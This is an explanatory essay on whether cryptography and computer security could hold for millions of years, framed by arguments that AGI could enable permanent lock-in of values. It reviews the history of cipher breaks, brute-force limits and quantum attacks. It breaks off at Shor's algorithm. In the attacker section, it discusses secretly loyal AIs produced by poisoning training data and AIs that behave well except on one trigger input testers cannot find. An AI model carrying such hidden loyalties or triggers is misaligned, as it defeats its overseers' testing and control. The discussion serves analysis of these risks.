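# Whether computer security and cryptography could hold against all attackers for geological time

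## What would have to stay secure, and against whom?

Computer security is the practice of protecting computers, and the data on them, from people who want to read, alter or take control of them. Many of its tools come from cryptography, which provides mathematical methods for hiding messages, detecting tampering and proving who sent what. Practitioners in both fields normally plan for years or decades, and they rarely consider whether their methods could hold against every attacker for millions of years. That question is of interest mostly because of an argument about artificial intelligence.

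Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let people build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim such institutions are feasible but say much less about how likely anyone is to build one. The values could be almost anything. Their examples include reverence for a particular religion, a ban on weapons of mass destruction and a guarantee of democratic decision-making, so the question matters both to people who want to preserve a liberal constitution and to people who fear a permanent tyranny.

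### The lock-in argument

The argument starts from a "dominant institution", a regime with uncontested military and economic power and as many loyal AI systems as it wants. Past regimes fell to invaders, to their own soldiers, or to heirs with different ideas. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, fell to invaders after twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues argue in three steps that AI could remove these causes of collapse, and each step depends on computers that nobody has tampered with.

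The regime first needs an exact record of its goals. It could store them as an AI that has spent a long time learning what the founders meant, which operators can start afresh whenever a new dilemma comes up. Digital error correction keeps the stored file exact. In the simplest version, the regime keeps many copies and trusts the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged between checks, independently of the others, a majority of five copies will be damaged about once in 100,000 checks, and a majority of eleven less than once in a billion.

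Finnveden and colleagues think it is fair to assume that copies fail independently when the cause is a small hardware fault, but say the assumption fails for larger interference. Redundancy protects a file well against loss but poorly against deliberate editing, because an attacker who finds one flaw in the software that runs on every storage site can make the same change to all eleven copies, and the altered version will then win the majority vote.

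The AI workers that keep a regime in power would also have to stay secure. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If loyal AI systems did every essential job, the regime's own supporters would have nobody to carry out a coup. But an AI's loyalty depends on its weights, which are numbers stored in a file, and anyone who can edit that file can change the AI's loyalty. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list ways someone might take over an automated army: political subversion, hidden backdoors, instructions slipped in by insiders, and cyber-warfare. They add that a cyber-attack, unlike other kinds of attack, can give the attacker control of the victim's forces instead of only disabling them.

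The last step is surveillance of everyone else. At the extreme, the regime assigns one loyal AI to watch each person. Renting eight high-end chips cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Finnveden and colleagues use an estimate that puts the chips' combined computing power at roughly that of a human brain or more, and they expect the price to fall a long way, so this surveillance looks affordable. Their answer to deliberately designed computer viruses looks somewhat circular, though. They say the regime would use surveillance to stop anyone from writing such viruses, but the surveillance runs on computers that a virus could infect.

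The paper does flag the problem in section 8.2, where it discusses how little control a regime could get away with and says "Our main uncertainty here is about cybersecurity." It suggests that a hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised that it could not do in a more decentralised world, then moves on to unauthorised space travel. Elsewhere, the paper rates the claim that a dominant institution could prevent disruption as "solid", and expresses more doubt about whether an AI's values would stay the same. Those two judgements are in tension, because if an outsider can rewrite the AI workforce, the regime loses both its loyal workers and its surveillance, and the steps that looked solid depend on them.

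Their confidence is highest for millions of years on Earth, because a regime could last that long by halting all change, including in technology. Such a regime would never introduce new flaws by installing new systems, but it would keep its old flaws, and its enemies could study the same systems for as long as they could hide from the surveillance.

The philosopher William MacAskill restated the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), with a constitution in place of a general set of goals. In his version, a global hegemon trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to want it enforced. The hegemon puts the AGI in control of the army and the police, either directly or by building every military robot to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in many places, and from time to time it reloads the original to check that the working versions, which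 learn as they go, still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means. The check is reliable only if the stored weights are secure, so someone has to be able to verify that nobody has altered or replaced them.

MacAskill adds two ideas that bear on how long the defences must last. One is technological maturity, a state in which nearly every possible technology has been discovered, so no new invention can upset the regime. The other is "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who can hold power for ten years might use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. If the periods kept doubling, seventeen of them would cover more than a million years, so the regime would not need million-year defences at the start.

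### The attackers

Ordinary security work begins by asking who the attacker is and what access they have. A regime built to last for geological time would face at least five kinds of attacker, with very different advantages.

Saboteurs inside the system start with the most access. Automation may remove the risk of disloyal generals, as Finnveden and colleagues expect. But it also requires engineers to write the software, administrators to hold the passwords and technicians to install the chips, at least until AI systems do that work too. MacAskill and Moorhouse name the staff of the companies that build the automated military as a possible source of a coup.

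A regime that wants to bind its own heirs also has to secure its machines against lawful successors. A new leader who inherits office legitimately also inherits the passwords, and every order from that leader is genuine. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, so the size of the effect is unclear. Security normally gives the rightful owner full control and everyone else none, but this regime would need machines that refuse certain orders from their rightful owner.

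The regime would also have to guard against copies of the enforcing AI with altered goals. Such a copy would have the original's skills, know its procedures and pass a casual check. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* (Banerjee, 2026) describes how an attacker who can tamper with an AI's training data could make it loyal to some principal and hide that loyalty from everyone else, including the developer. If the tampering happens before the regime stores its master copy, every reset to that copy would restore the secret loyalty. Testing helps, but Finnveden and colleagues concede that an AI could behave well on every input except one that testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a certain huge number. The AI could check those factors instantly, but the testers might never find them. They suggest supervising the AI more closely whenever such an input turns up, and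 using tools to read its internal computations.

The regime's subjects, human or AI, have the least access and the most time. Over a million years, a population under surveillance will include many clever people, any of whom might notice a weakness. Subject AIs are harder to guard against, because a loyal AI may not understand what a much more capable one is doing. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think a dominant institution might have to forbid any AI better than its own.

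The regime may also have to stay secure against outsiders. By definition, a dominant institution has no rival on Earth, and Finnveden and colleagues expect contact with aliens to be billions of years away. But the regime must first survive until it becomes dominant, which may never happen. In an earlier essay on lock-in, *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky reviews the forces that have kept societies changing and judges that attack from outside is the one technology seems least likely to remove. Karnofsky also describes ways this threat might fade, such as a lasting lead for whoever builds advanced AI first or a negotiated division of the galaxy. Such a division would create another security problem, because each party would have to trust machines that the other built and guards.

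### How cryptography protects a command

Suppose the regime's central AI orders a patrol robot to guard a dam. The order travels over a network that an attacker can read and write to.

The sender encrypts the order to hide it. Encryption uses a key, which is a long secret number, to scramble a message into ciphertext that only someone with the right key can unscramble. Encryption alone does not stop anyone from altering the order, so the sender also needs a way to make changes visible. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length. According to NIST, the US standards institute, changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different result. The robot can therefore compare a gigabyte of new software with a fingerprint a few dozen characters long, but it still has to know that the fingerprint came from the regime.

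An authentication code solves that for two parties who share a secret key. The sender combines the order with the key to make a short tag, and the robot, which holds the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the order if the two differ. According to NIST's glossary entry *message authentication code (MAC)*, the code detects both accidental and intentional modifications. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so an attacker who captures a single robot and extracts its key can forge orders to every machine that shares that key.

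A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The central AI signs orders with a secret key, and the robots check the signatures with a matching public key that anyone may see. An attacker who captures a robot therefore learns nothing that helps them forge orders. NIST's entry *digital signature* describes signatures as protecting authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality, so a secret order must also be encrypted.

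Most of these protections offer only computational security, which means they hold only while some mathematical problem would take the attacker too much computation to solve. Signatures of the kind just described can never offer more, because the public key determines the matching secret key, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every secret key until one fitted. Information-theoretic security is stronger and holds even against that attacker, because what the attacker can see does not contain enough information to pick out the right answer. The difference matters little over a decade, but over a million years computational security depends on nobody ever finding a shortcut, or at least on the defenders learning of any shortcut before an attacker does.

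An attacker may not need to break the mathematics. If the robot's software sets aside room for a message of a thousand characters and never checks the length, an attacker can send five thousand. The extra characters overwrite the memory that holds the robot's own instructions, and the robot begins to run the attacker's program before it has checked any signature, even though the signature scheme is sound. The missing length check is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use. The long message is an exploit, a working method of using that flaw.

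### Three requirements with different lifetimes

"Secure for a million years" runs together several demands, and they differ a good deal in how long each has to hold.

Encryption has to protect a secret for as long as the secret matters. An attacker can record ciphertext today, store it and wait for better ways to decrypt it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Information Security Buzz, an industry news site, explains that sensitive data often keeps its value for many years, which makes quantum computers a pressing threat before anyone has built a large enough one. Replacing the encryption scheme later does not protect messages the attacker already holds. The regime may have few secrets that matter for so long, however. The constitution in MacAskill's scheme could be public, and information about troop movements loses its value within weeks. The most likely exceptions are designs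 for weapons that could threaten the regime, and perhaps the weights of its own AI systems, which an enemy could study for weaknesses.

A signature on a command is much easier to protect, because it has to resist forgery only until the regime replaces the scheme and its machines stop accepting the old one. Someone who learns to forge signatures under the retired scheme a century later could fake a historical command but couldn't use it to control the machines. Planners already act on this difference. AppViewX's *Key Takeaways from the Latest NIST Guidance on Transitioning to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, which summarizes draft US guidance on the move to quantum-resistant schemes, prioritizes the methods for agreeing on encryption keys and lets authentication follow later.

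An old signature still matters if the regime relies on it to recognise its original constitution or its master copy of the AI. A forger who breaks the signature scheme can then pass off a different version as the original, so the regime has to sign those files again under each new scheme before the old one is broken.

The machines that carry out commands have to stay secure indefinitely. A leaked secret or a forged order does only the harm that follows from that secret or order, but an attacker who takes over the machines can use them to stop the regime from taking them back. If one robot is hijacked, the others can deal with it. But the regime must never lose control of enough machines at once, or of the few that instruct all the rest, to make recovery impossible.

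No single scheme has to last a million years, and governments already assume that theirs will not. *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025), a draft guide for US agencies, includes sections on how long to use each type of key, how to move systems to new algorithms and how security decreases over time. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) sets out how NIST expects to replace the signature and key-establishment schemes that a quantum computer could break. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency pressed operators of national security systems to make the same move faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that readiness was now measured by agility, the ability to swap schemes quickly, rather than by faith in any one algorithm.

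If the regime replaces its components over time, its security depends on each handover. To change signature schemes, it creates a new pair of keys, signs the new public key with the old secret key, and sends it to every machine. Each machine checks the old signature, accepts the new key and from then on refuses the old one. An attacker who learns to forge the old signature before every machine has made the switch can send out their own public key, and the machines that still accept the old key will install it. Every later replacement on those machines then traces back to the attacker's key. Replacing the software, the chips and the AI systems carries the same risk.

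If each scheme is used for, say, thirty years before being replaced, a million years takes about 33,000 handovers, and control has to pass intact through all of them. MacAskill's doubling periods would cut the number to a couple of dozen at most, but only if the time each scheme stays safe also kept doubling, and nothing in the lock-in argument shows that it would.

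## How long have cryptographic schemes lasted so far?

Thirty years would be a long time for a cryptographic scheme to remain unbroken. The table lists twelve well-known schemes and the year in which someone first had a practical attack on each.

| Scheme | Introduced | First practical break | Cost of the break | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigma, a cipher machine | 1923 | 1932 | A few Polish mathematicians, helped by a spy's documents | Faulty use, plus design flaws |
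| RSA-129, a 129-digit RSA key | 1977 | 1994 | About 1,600 volunteered computers for eight months | Key too short |
| DES, encryption | 1977 | 1997 | Thousands of volunteered computers for about three months | Key too short |
| Merkle–Hellman knapsack, encryption | 1978 | 1982 | Very little computing | Structural flaw |
| McEliece, encryption | 1978 | 2008 at the original key size; none at larger sizes | About a week on 200 processors for one message | Key too short |
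| RC4, encryption | 1987 | 2001 | A few hours of listening to a busy Wi-Fi network | Faulty use, plus a structural flaw |
| MD5, hash function | 1992 | 2004 | An hour on a computer cluster | Structural flaw |
| SHA-1, hash function | 1995 | 2017 | About $110,000 of cloud computing | Structural flaw |
| AES, encryption | 1998 | None by December 2026 | – | – |
| SHA-2, hash functions | 2001 | None by December 2026 | – | – |
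| Rainbow, signatures | 2005 | 2022 | 53 hours on a laptop | Structural flaw |
| SIKE, key agreement | 2011 | 2022 | 62 minutes on one processor core | Structural flaw |

Attackers have broken nine of these schemes, not counting Enigma but counting McEliece's at its original key size. The nine lasted a median of 17 years, and only McEliece's lasted at least 30.

AES and SHA-2 are unbroken in the sense that published attacks work only on weakened versions. AES with a 128-bit key, for instance, scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and an attack that Anthropic's AI found in July 2026 works on seven of them. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Aumasson (2026) considers this attack no threat to the full scheme.

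### Why they failed

DES, the US encryption standard of 1977, had a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that same year that a $20 million machine could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours without any new mathematics. The remedy was to use longer keys, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. AES keys have at least 128 bits.

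The RSA-129 challenge was broken for a related reason, but the forecast published with it was much less accurate. RSA is a public-key scheme that depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, along with an estimate by Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored the 129-digit number in 1994.

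Faster computers explain only part of that error. The RSA paper, published six months after Gardner's column, estimated that factoring a 200-digit number, a far harder problem, would take 3.8 billion years using a method by Richard Schroeppel. The estimate had therefore shrunk more than ten-million-fold before computers had improved much. Jens Franke's team in Bonn factored a 200-digit number in 2005. RSA survives with longer keys, though a large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break those too.

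Longer keys help much less when the mathematics has a structural flaw. The Merkle–Hellman knapsack began with a secret list of numbers, each bigger than the sum of all those before it, such as 2, 3, 7, 14. With such a list, it is easy to tell which numbers add up to a given total. The public key disguised the list by multiplying every number by a secret value and keeping only the remainders from a division. In 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise, and making the list longer slowed this attack only slightly.

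Rainbow is a less clear-cut case. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations, and the signer knows a hidden family of solutions. Beullens's *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* describes an attack in which the attacker picks a random vector, which turns the search for one of the hidden solutions into a much smaller system of equations. For the smallest keys, a laptop solves this system in about three and a half hours, and roughly one guess in fifteen works, so the attack takes 53 hours on average. One hidden solution is then enough to recover the rest of the key. Against the largest keys the attack would still take about 2²⁰⁶ operations, so anyone cautious enough to use them would have been safe from it.

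The last kind of failure comes from how people use a scheme. Enigma had roughly ten quadrillion daily settings in 1932, far too many to try by hand. But German operators had to choose a three-letter key for each message and type it twice at the start. Marian Rejewski used those repeated letters, along with documents that a German spy had sold to French intelligence, to work out the machine's internal wiring.

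Something similar happened to RC4 when the designers of WEP, an early Wi-Fi security system, adopted it. WEP made a new key for each packet of data by putting a short number in front of a fixed secret, and sent the number unencrypted. In 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Shamir showed that RC4's output leaks the fixed secret when keys are related in this way. RC4 was also weak outside WEP, because its output is slightly biased even under ordinary keys. By 2015 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens could exploit those biases to recover a web login cookie in about three days.

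### SHA-1: twelve years of warning

An attacker defeats a hash function like SHA-1 by finding a collision, two different files with the same fingerprint. Signing software normally signs the fingerprint rather than the whole file. An attacker can therefore prepare a harmless order and a harmful one that collide, persuade someone to sign the harmless one, and attach that signature to the harmful one.

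SHA-1 produces 160-bit fingerprints, so an attacker hashing random files would need about 2⁸⁰ attempts to find two with the same fingerprint. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published a method that needed about 2⁶⁹. They tracked how small differences between two inputs spread through the function's 80 steps, and chose differences that would cancel out by the end. The attack was only theoretical, because nobody outside a government could have paid for that much computing.

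The attack then got cheaper in stages. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011. In 2012 Bruce Schneier used an improved attack to estimate that a collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. In 2015 *Freestart collision for full SHA-1*, by Stevens, Karpman and Peyrin, reported a collision in SHA-1's inner component, found after ten days of computing on 64 graphics processors. This was a partial success because the researchers could choose the starting state, which a real attacker could not do. The new cost estimate that followed was $75,000 to $120,000, according to SecurityWeek.

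In February 2017, Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues produced a real collision, two PDF documents that look different but have the same fingerprint (*The First Collision for Full SHA-1*). It took about 2⁶³ SHA-1 computations, equivalent to 6,500 years on one ordinary processor plus 100 years on one graphics processor, split across many processors running in parallel. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* puts the cost at $110,000. In 2020, Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin cut the cost of a more flexible collision, in which the attacker can choose how each file begins, to about $45,000.

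Schneier's forecast was off by about a year in date and less than a factor of two in cost, while Rivest's was off by many orders of magnitude. Schneier already knew of an attack and only had to predict the price of computing, whereas Rivest's figure also depended on nobody finding a better mathematical method.

According to *The First Collision for Full SHA-1*, software still relied on SHA-1 in 2017 to sign documents and website certificates, partly because companies had been warned for eleven years that a collision was possible but had never seen one. Methics' *SHA-1 hash collision demonstrated at predicted cost levels* records that the first MD5 collision had come earlier, in 2004, after an hour on a cluster, and that by 2013 a single PC could produce one in under a second.

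These collision attacks require the attacker to prepare both files. Nobody has published a practical way to find a second file with the same SHA-1 fingerprint as an existing file written by someone else. If a regime used SHA-1 to guard a fixed constitution, a forger a century later would need this harder attack, but a saboteur who helped draft the original could use a collision attack.

### SIKE: no usable warning

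In 2011, David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, the method behind SIKE. It lets two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel, and its designers meant it to resist quantum computers. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* describes it as a pair of walks through an enormous network. Each point in the network is an elliptic curve, and each link is a map that turns one curve into another. Alice and Bob start at the same point, take secret random walks and announce where they ended. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's end point. The scheme ensures that both arrive at the same point, which is their shared key.

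An eavesdropper sees the end points but not the routes. The best general attack known before 2022 needed around 2¹⁰⁸ steps for the smallest recommended version. However, Alice and Bob also had to publish where their secret maps sent certain points on the starting curve, because otherwise neither could repeat a walk from the other's end point.

By 2022 SIKE had a good reputation. Costello's *The Case for SIKE* began its list of arguments for the scheme with "A decade unscathed". On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round of its competition for post-quantum schemes. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted a program that broke it.

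Decru was trying to extend SIDH when he noticed that the approach might work as an attack. While reading about the subject, he and Castryck came across a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997. Castryck told Quanta Magazine that the attack followed in one or two days.

Sutherland (2022) explains in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that the attack recovers Bob's walk piece by piece. The attacker guesses Bob's first step or two, then combines two curves into a two-dimensional surface. Bob's extra information gives directions for a walk through a second network, made of such surfaces. In the smallest version of SIKE, fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ of these surfaces split into two curves. Kani's theorem implies that a correct guess leads to a surface that splits. A wrong guess almost never does, so the attacker can confirm each piece of Bob's walk separately.

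At first, the program took 62 minutes to break the smallest version of SIKE on a single core and, according to Sutherland, about 20 hours to break the largest. By the following April, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023) reported times of 10 minutes and 3 hours 15 minutes. Longer keys could not have made the scheme secure, because the attacker's work grows only modestly with key length.

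It is debatable whether there was any warning of the attack. Jonathan Katz of the University of Maryland said in an article carried by StatNano (2022) that it seemed to come out of nowhere. But Sutherland notes that the extra information had always worried people, and Castryck and Decru list earlier attacks on variants of the scheme. None of those attacks weakened the versions NIST was considering, so a user watching for a gradual decline like SHA-1's would have seen nothing to act on.

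The theorem that broke SIKE was fourteen years older than SIDH, so the scheme was already insecure when its inventors published it. It lasted eleven years because nobody had applied the theorem to it. Kristin Lauter, who had helped develop this branch of cryptography and had also worked on the surfaces used in the attack, told Quanta Magazine "shame on me" for not thinking of it.

### An estimate of the break rate

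The eleven schemes in the table introduced since 1977 give a rough rate of breaks. Measured from each scheme's introduction to its break, or to 2026 if it is unbroken, they total 200 scheme-years with nine breaks, or 4.5% a year. This counts McEliece at its original key size. If breaks arrive at random, the 95% range for a sample this small is about 2% to 8.5%. If RSA and McEliece with longer keys count as the same schemes, both are unbroken, and the rate falls to seven breaks in 250 scheme-years, or 2.8% a year, with a range of about 1% to 6%.

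If schemes broke at a steady 4.5% a year, half would be broken within about 15 years and three-quarters within 30, so replacing them every 30 years would usually be too late.

The range accounts only for chance in a small sample. The choice of schemes introduces a larger error, because these schemes are famous and some are famous because they broke. A fairer method is to pick a whole group at the start and follow it. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, did this with all 69 submissions that NIST posted in 2017 at the start of its post-quantum competition. By November 2023, cryptographers had broken 33 of them, or 48%. Bernstein counted a submission as broken if its smallest version was easier to attack than AES with a 128-bit key. This test is looser than the table's, but in 20 of the 33 cases someone had demonstrated the attack.

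Most breaks of the post-quantum submissions came early. Bernstein and Lange (2020), in *Crypto horror stories*, count eight submissions attacked by the end of 2017, within days of their release. By the end of the first round in January 2019, little more than a year after release, Bernstein's tally had reached 21, or about 30% of the submissions. Similarly, roughly a third of the 15 submissions to the earlier competition that produced AES were broken within twelve months. Of the 48 post-quantum schemes that survived the first round, another 12 were broken over nearly five years, or about 6% a year.

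That later figure is close to the table's, but the agreement may be partly luck because the 12 breaks were not independent. One advance broke four related schemes at once, and all 12 breaks trace back to about seven attacks. The drop from 30% to 6% is more solid evidence, and it suggests that the hazard rate falls with age as attackers eliminate the weakest designs. Nobody has followed a group like this long enough to see whether the rate keeps falling.

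### From fifty years to a million

Whether the hazard rate keeps falling matters more than its present value, and fifty years of data cannot rule out any of three possibilities. If the rate stays at 4.5% forever, a given scheme's chance of lasting a million years is about one in 10¹⁹⁵⁰⁰. If it instead falls in inverse proportion to age, so that a scheme always has even odds of doubling its age, the 48-year-old McEliece design has about one chance in 21,000. If one scheme in ten has no flaw to find, a randomly chosen scheme has at least a one in ten chance.

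More data of the same kind would not help much. If something has never failed in a given number of years, we can be 95% confident that its yearly failure rate is below about three divided by that number. AES, SHA-2 and McEliece with enlarged keys have a combined record of about 100 years without a break, which shows only that the rate is below about 3% a year. Showing that it is below one in a million a year would take three million scheme-years without a break.

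Bernstein discusses a pessimistic model by Daniel Brown in which every scheme is breakable and the chance of finding the break approaches 100% as people spend more time looking. Bernstein objects that the model is hard to test, because a broken scheme confirms it and an unbroken one can be explained by saying people haven't looked for long enough. The opposite belief, that a scheme still unbroken after decades of study will probably never be broken, is also hard to test.

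The record is also biased in both directions. AES and SHA-2 are not typical schemes. NIST chose AES from 15 candidates, and cryptographers have since studied it more closely than almost anything else in the field, so its hazard rate is probably well below average. The table's rate may therefore be too pessimistic for the schemes a careful regime would use.

Expert selection has a mixed record, though. NIST took 28 of the 69 original submissions into its second round, and by November 2023 attackers had broken 10 of them. They had broken only two of the 20 then-unbroken submissions that NIST passed over. Bernstein calculates that random selection would do this badly less than 1% of the time, but cautions that related schemes tend to be broken together. NIST may have favoured speed over security. Or its choices may have drawn attackers towards the schemes it picked, leaving flaws in the others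 undiscovered, since a scheme can stay unbroken for years if few people attack it. Rainbow fits the second explanation. Beullens reports that work on attacking it had settled down after 2008 and picked up again only when it entered the competition.

Other breaks are missing from the list because they were kept secret. Polish and British codebreakers kept their success against Enigma largely secret until the 1970s, so for about forty years a public table like this one would have shown the machine as unbroken. IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) knew by 1974 of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful general method of attack, but academics published it only in 1990. *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards* (Bernstein, 2022) describes an internal NSA history that outsiders obtained after years of requests, with parts still classified. The number of secret breaks today is unknown,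 but any that exist make the true rate higher than the public record shows.

All these figures come from attacks by a fairly small number of people, so the rates per year depend on how much attention those people gave the schemes. SIKE's fatal flaw was present from the first day, and a much larger or faster group of attackers might have found it in a week. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, reports that in July 2026 an AI found a weakness in the signature scheme HAWK that years of expert review had missed. A scheme that withstood a long search by such systems would deserve more trust than one that only people had tried to break. People have been testing AES for 28 years, but judging by published work, AI systems have tested it very little.

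## What could an attacker gain from a million years of computing or a quantum computer?

Even if AES has no flaws, an attacker can still try every key. This takes only computers and time, and the enemies of a regime that lasted a million years would have plenty of time.

Extra time alone helps an attacker surprisingly little. Each added bit of key length doubles the work, so an attacker who could try every 100-bit key in one year would need about a million years to try every 120-bit key. A designer can offset those million years by making keys about 20 bits longer, which takes very little extra computing.

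### Trying every key

Keys of 128 bits, the shortest that AES allows, are probably too short for geological time. The Bitcoin network, perhaps the largest guessing machine ever built, made about 10²¹ guesses a second in 2025. If it could test AES keys at that rate, it would need about 10 billion years to try every 128-bit key. An attacker with a million years would need 10,000 such networks, which an advanced civilisation could conceivably build. Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* imagines 10²³ engineered algae floating in the ocean. If each cell tested a million keys a second, they would find a 128-bit key in just over a century.

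AES also comes with 256-bit keys, and physics limits an attacker's search for one. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the computer's temperature. The natural temperature to assume is about 3 kelvin, that of the radiation filling empty space. An attacker could cool the computer further, but Hansen (2014) points out in *GPG's vulnerability to brute force* that running a heat pump to do so also takes energy.

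At 3 kelvin, Landauer's limit is about 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules per bit. Suppose the attacker's computer erases only one bit for each key it tries, though a real test would erase thousands. There are 2²⁵⁶ keys, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, so the search needs at least

1.2 × 10⁷⁷ × 2.9 × 10⁻²³ ≈ 3 × 10⁵⁴ joules.

The Sun gives out about 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year, so the attacker would need almost 3 × 10²⁰ years of sunlight, or the lifetime output of more than 25 billion Suns. The same calculation for a 128-bit key gives 10¹⁶ joules, which a large power station produces in about four months.

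This argument has a well-known loophole. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, and a reversible computer need not erase any, because it keeps enough to run every step backwards. May (1996) raised this on a mailing list after someone calculated how many supernovas it would take to search for a 256-bit key, and added that some people doubted such computers were feasible. In 2001 Ian, a contributor to another list, called Schneier's version of the energy argument incorrect for the same reason. Nobody has built a reversible computer that comes close to Landauer's limit, but no known law of physics forbids one.

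A reversible computer would still be limited by the mass of its hardware. If a one-gram chip could test a trillion keys a second, trying every 256-bit key in a million years would take chips with roughly a million times the mass of the Milky Way. Chips a billion times faster would still weigh more than a billion Suns. These figures depend on a guess about future chips, so they are less certain than a law of physics, but the conclusion would hold even if the guess were far too low.

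The margin is smaller over the trillions of years that Finnveden and colleagues also consider. As the universe expands, the background radiation cools, and in a trillion years it should be more than 10²⁴ times colder than now. Landauer's limit would fall in proportion, and keys would need about 80 more bits to compensate.

### Grover's search

A quantum computer can search for a key faster than an ordinary computer. Its basic unit is the qubit, which can hold a mixture of 0 and 1, so 128 qubits can hold a mixture of all the 128-bit keys. Each key in the mixture has a number called its amplitude. Reading the qubits gives one key at random, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude. The computer therefore benefits from holding every key only if it can raise the right key's amplitude before reading the qubits.

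In 1996 Lov Grover found a way to do this. Suppose there are only four keys, each starting with an amplitude of ½. The computer tests all four in superposition and flips the sign of the one that works, so its amplitude becomes −½. The average of the four amplitudes is now ¼. The computer then reflects every amplitude about that average, moving it to the same distance on the other side. The three wrong keys go from ½ to 0, and the right key goes from −½ to 1. Reading the qubits now gives the right key with certainty, after a single test.

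With more keys, each round raises the right key's amplitude only a little. For *N* keys, the computer needs about (π/4)√*N* rounds, or 785 for a million keys, while ordinary guessing takes 500,000 tests on average. This effectively halves the length of the key, since the square root of 2¹²⁸ is 2⁶⁴.

No quantum algorithm can do better than Grover's if testing keys is the only way to learn about them. Zalka's *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* sets out and sharpens the proof, which compares two runs of the same algorithm. In one run every key fails, and in the other a single key works. Both runs start in the same state, and the computer can find the key only if the two states are far apart by the end. Each test moves them apart by a limited amount, and because any of the *N* keys could be the right one, the algorithm has to spread its effort over all of them. After *T* tests,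 the squared distances for all *N* possible keys add up to at most 4*T*². Finding the key reliably needs a total of about 2*N*, so *T* must be at least about √(*N*/2). Zalka then closes the small gap between this bound and the number of tests Grover's method uses, proving the method exactly optimal.

The proof treats the cipher as a black box that only returns yes or no. But the design of AES is public, and the proof does not cover attacks that exploit it.

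Grover's method also gains less than an ordinary search from being split among many machines. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, Valsorda gives the example of a 64-bit key that one processor would take 3,000 years to find by ordinary search. With 65,536 processors, the search takes 16 days and the total work is unchanged. If an attacker splits a Grover search among 65,536 quantum computers, each has 65,536 times fewer keys to search but needs only 256 times fewer rounds, because the number of rounds grows with the square root of the number of keys. In general, *S* machines finish only √*S* times sooner. Zalka proved that this limit applies to any quantum search of a black box, and a hybrid scheme in *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm* (2026) improves only slightly on one standard way of sharing the work.

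A quantum computer that did a billion rounds a second would find a 128-bit key in 2⁶⁴ rounds, or about 600 years, ignoring the factor of π/4. Finishing in one year would take around 340,000 machines. A 256-bit key needs 2¹²⁸ rounds, which would take one machine about 10²² years. Finishing in a million years would mean going 10¹⁶ times faster, which requires about 10³² machines. At a kilogram each, they would weigh more than 50 times as much as the Sun.

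A billion rounds a second is a very generous assumption, because each round has to run all of AES as a quantum circuit. Valsorda assumes a circuit in which 232 slow operations must run in sequence, each taking a microsecond. On those assumptions, finding a 128-bit key within ten years would take about 140 trillion quantum computers. NIST likewise expects AES with 128-bit keys to stay secure for decades.

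That conclusion holds for ordinary purposes but not over a million years. A search that can run 100,000 times longer needs 10 billion times fewer machines, so Valsorda's figure of 140 trillion machines falls to about 14,000. A regime planning for geological time should therefore use 256-bit keys from the start. The US National Security Agency already requires them for national security systems, according to PostQuantum's *Quantum Computing for Cybersecurity Professionals*. Valsorda thinks this is mainly because the agency prefers one very high security level for everything, rather than because of quantum computers.

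### Shor's algorithm

A quantum computer can exploit the structure of RSA and elliptic-curve schemes. In 1994 Peter Shor found an algorithm that factors large numbers by turning factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with the number 77.

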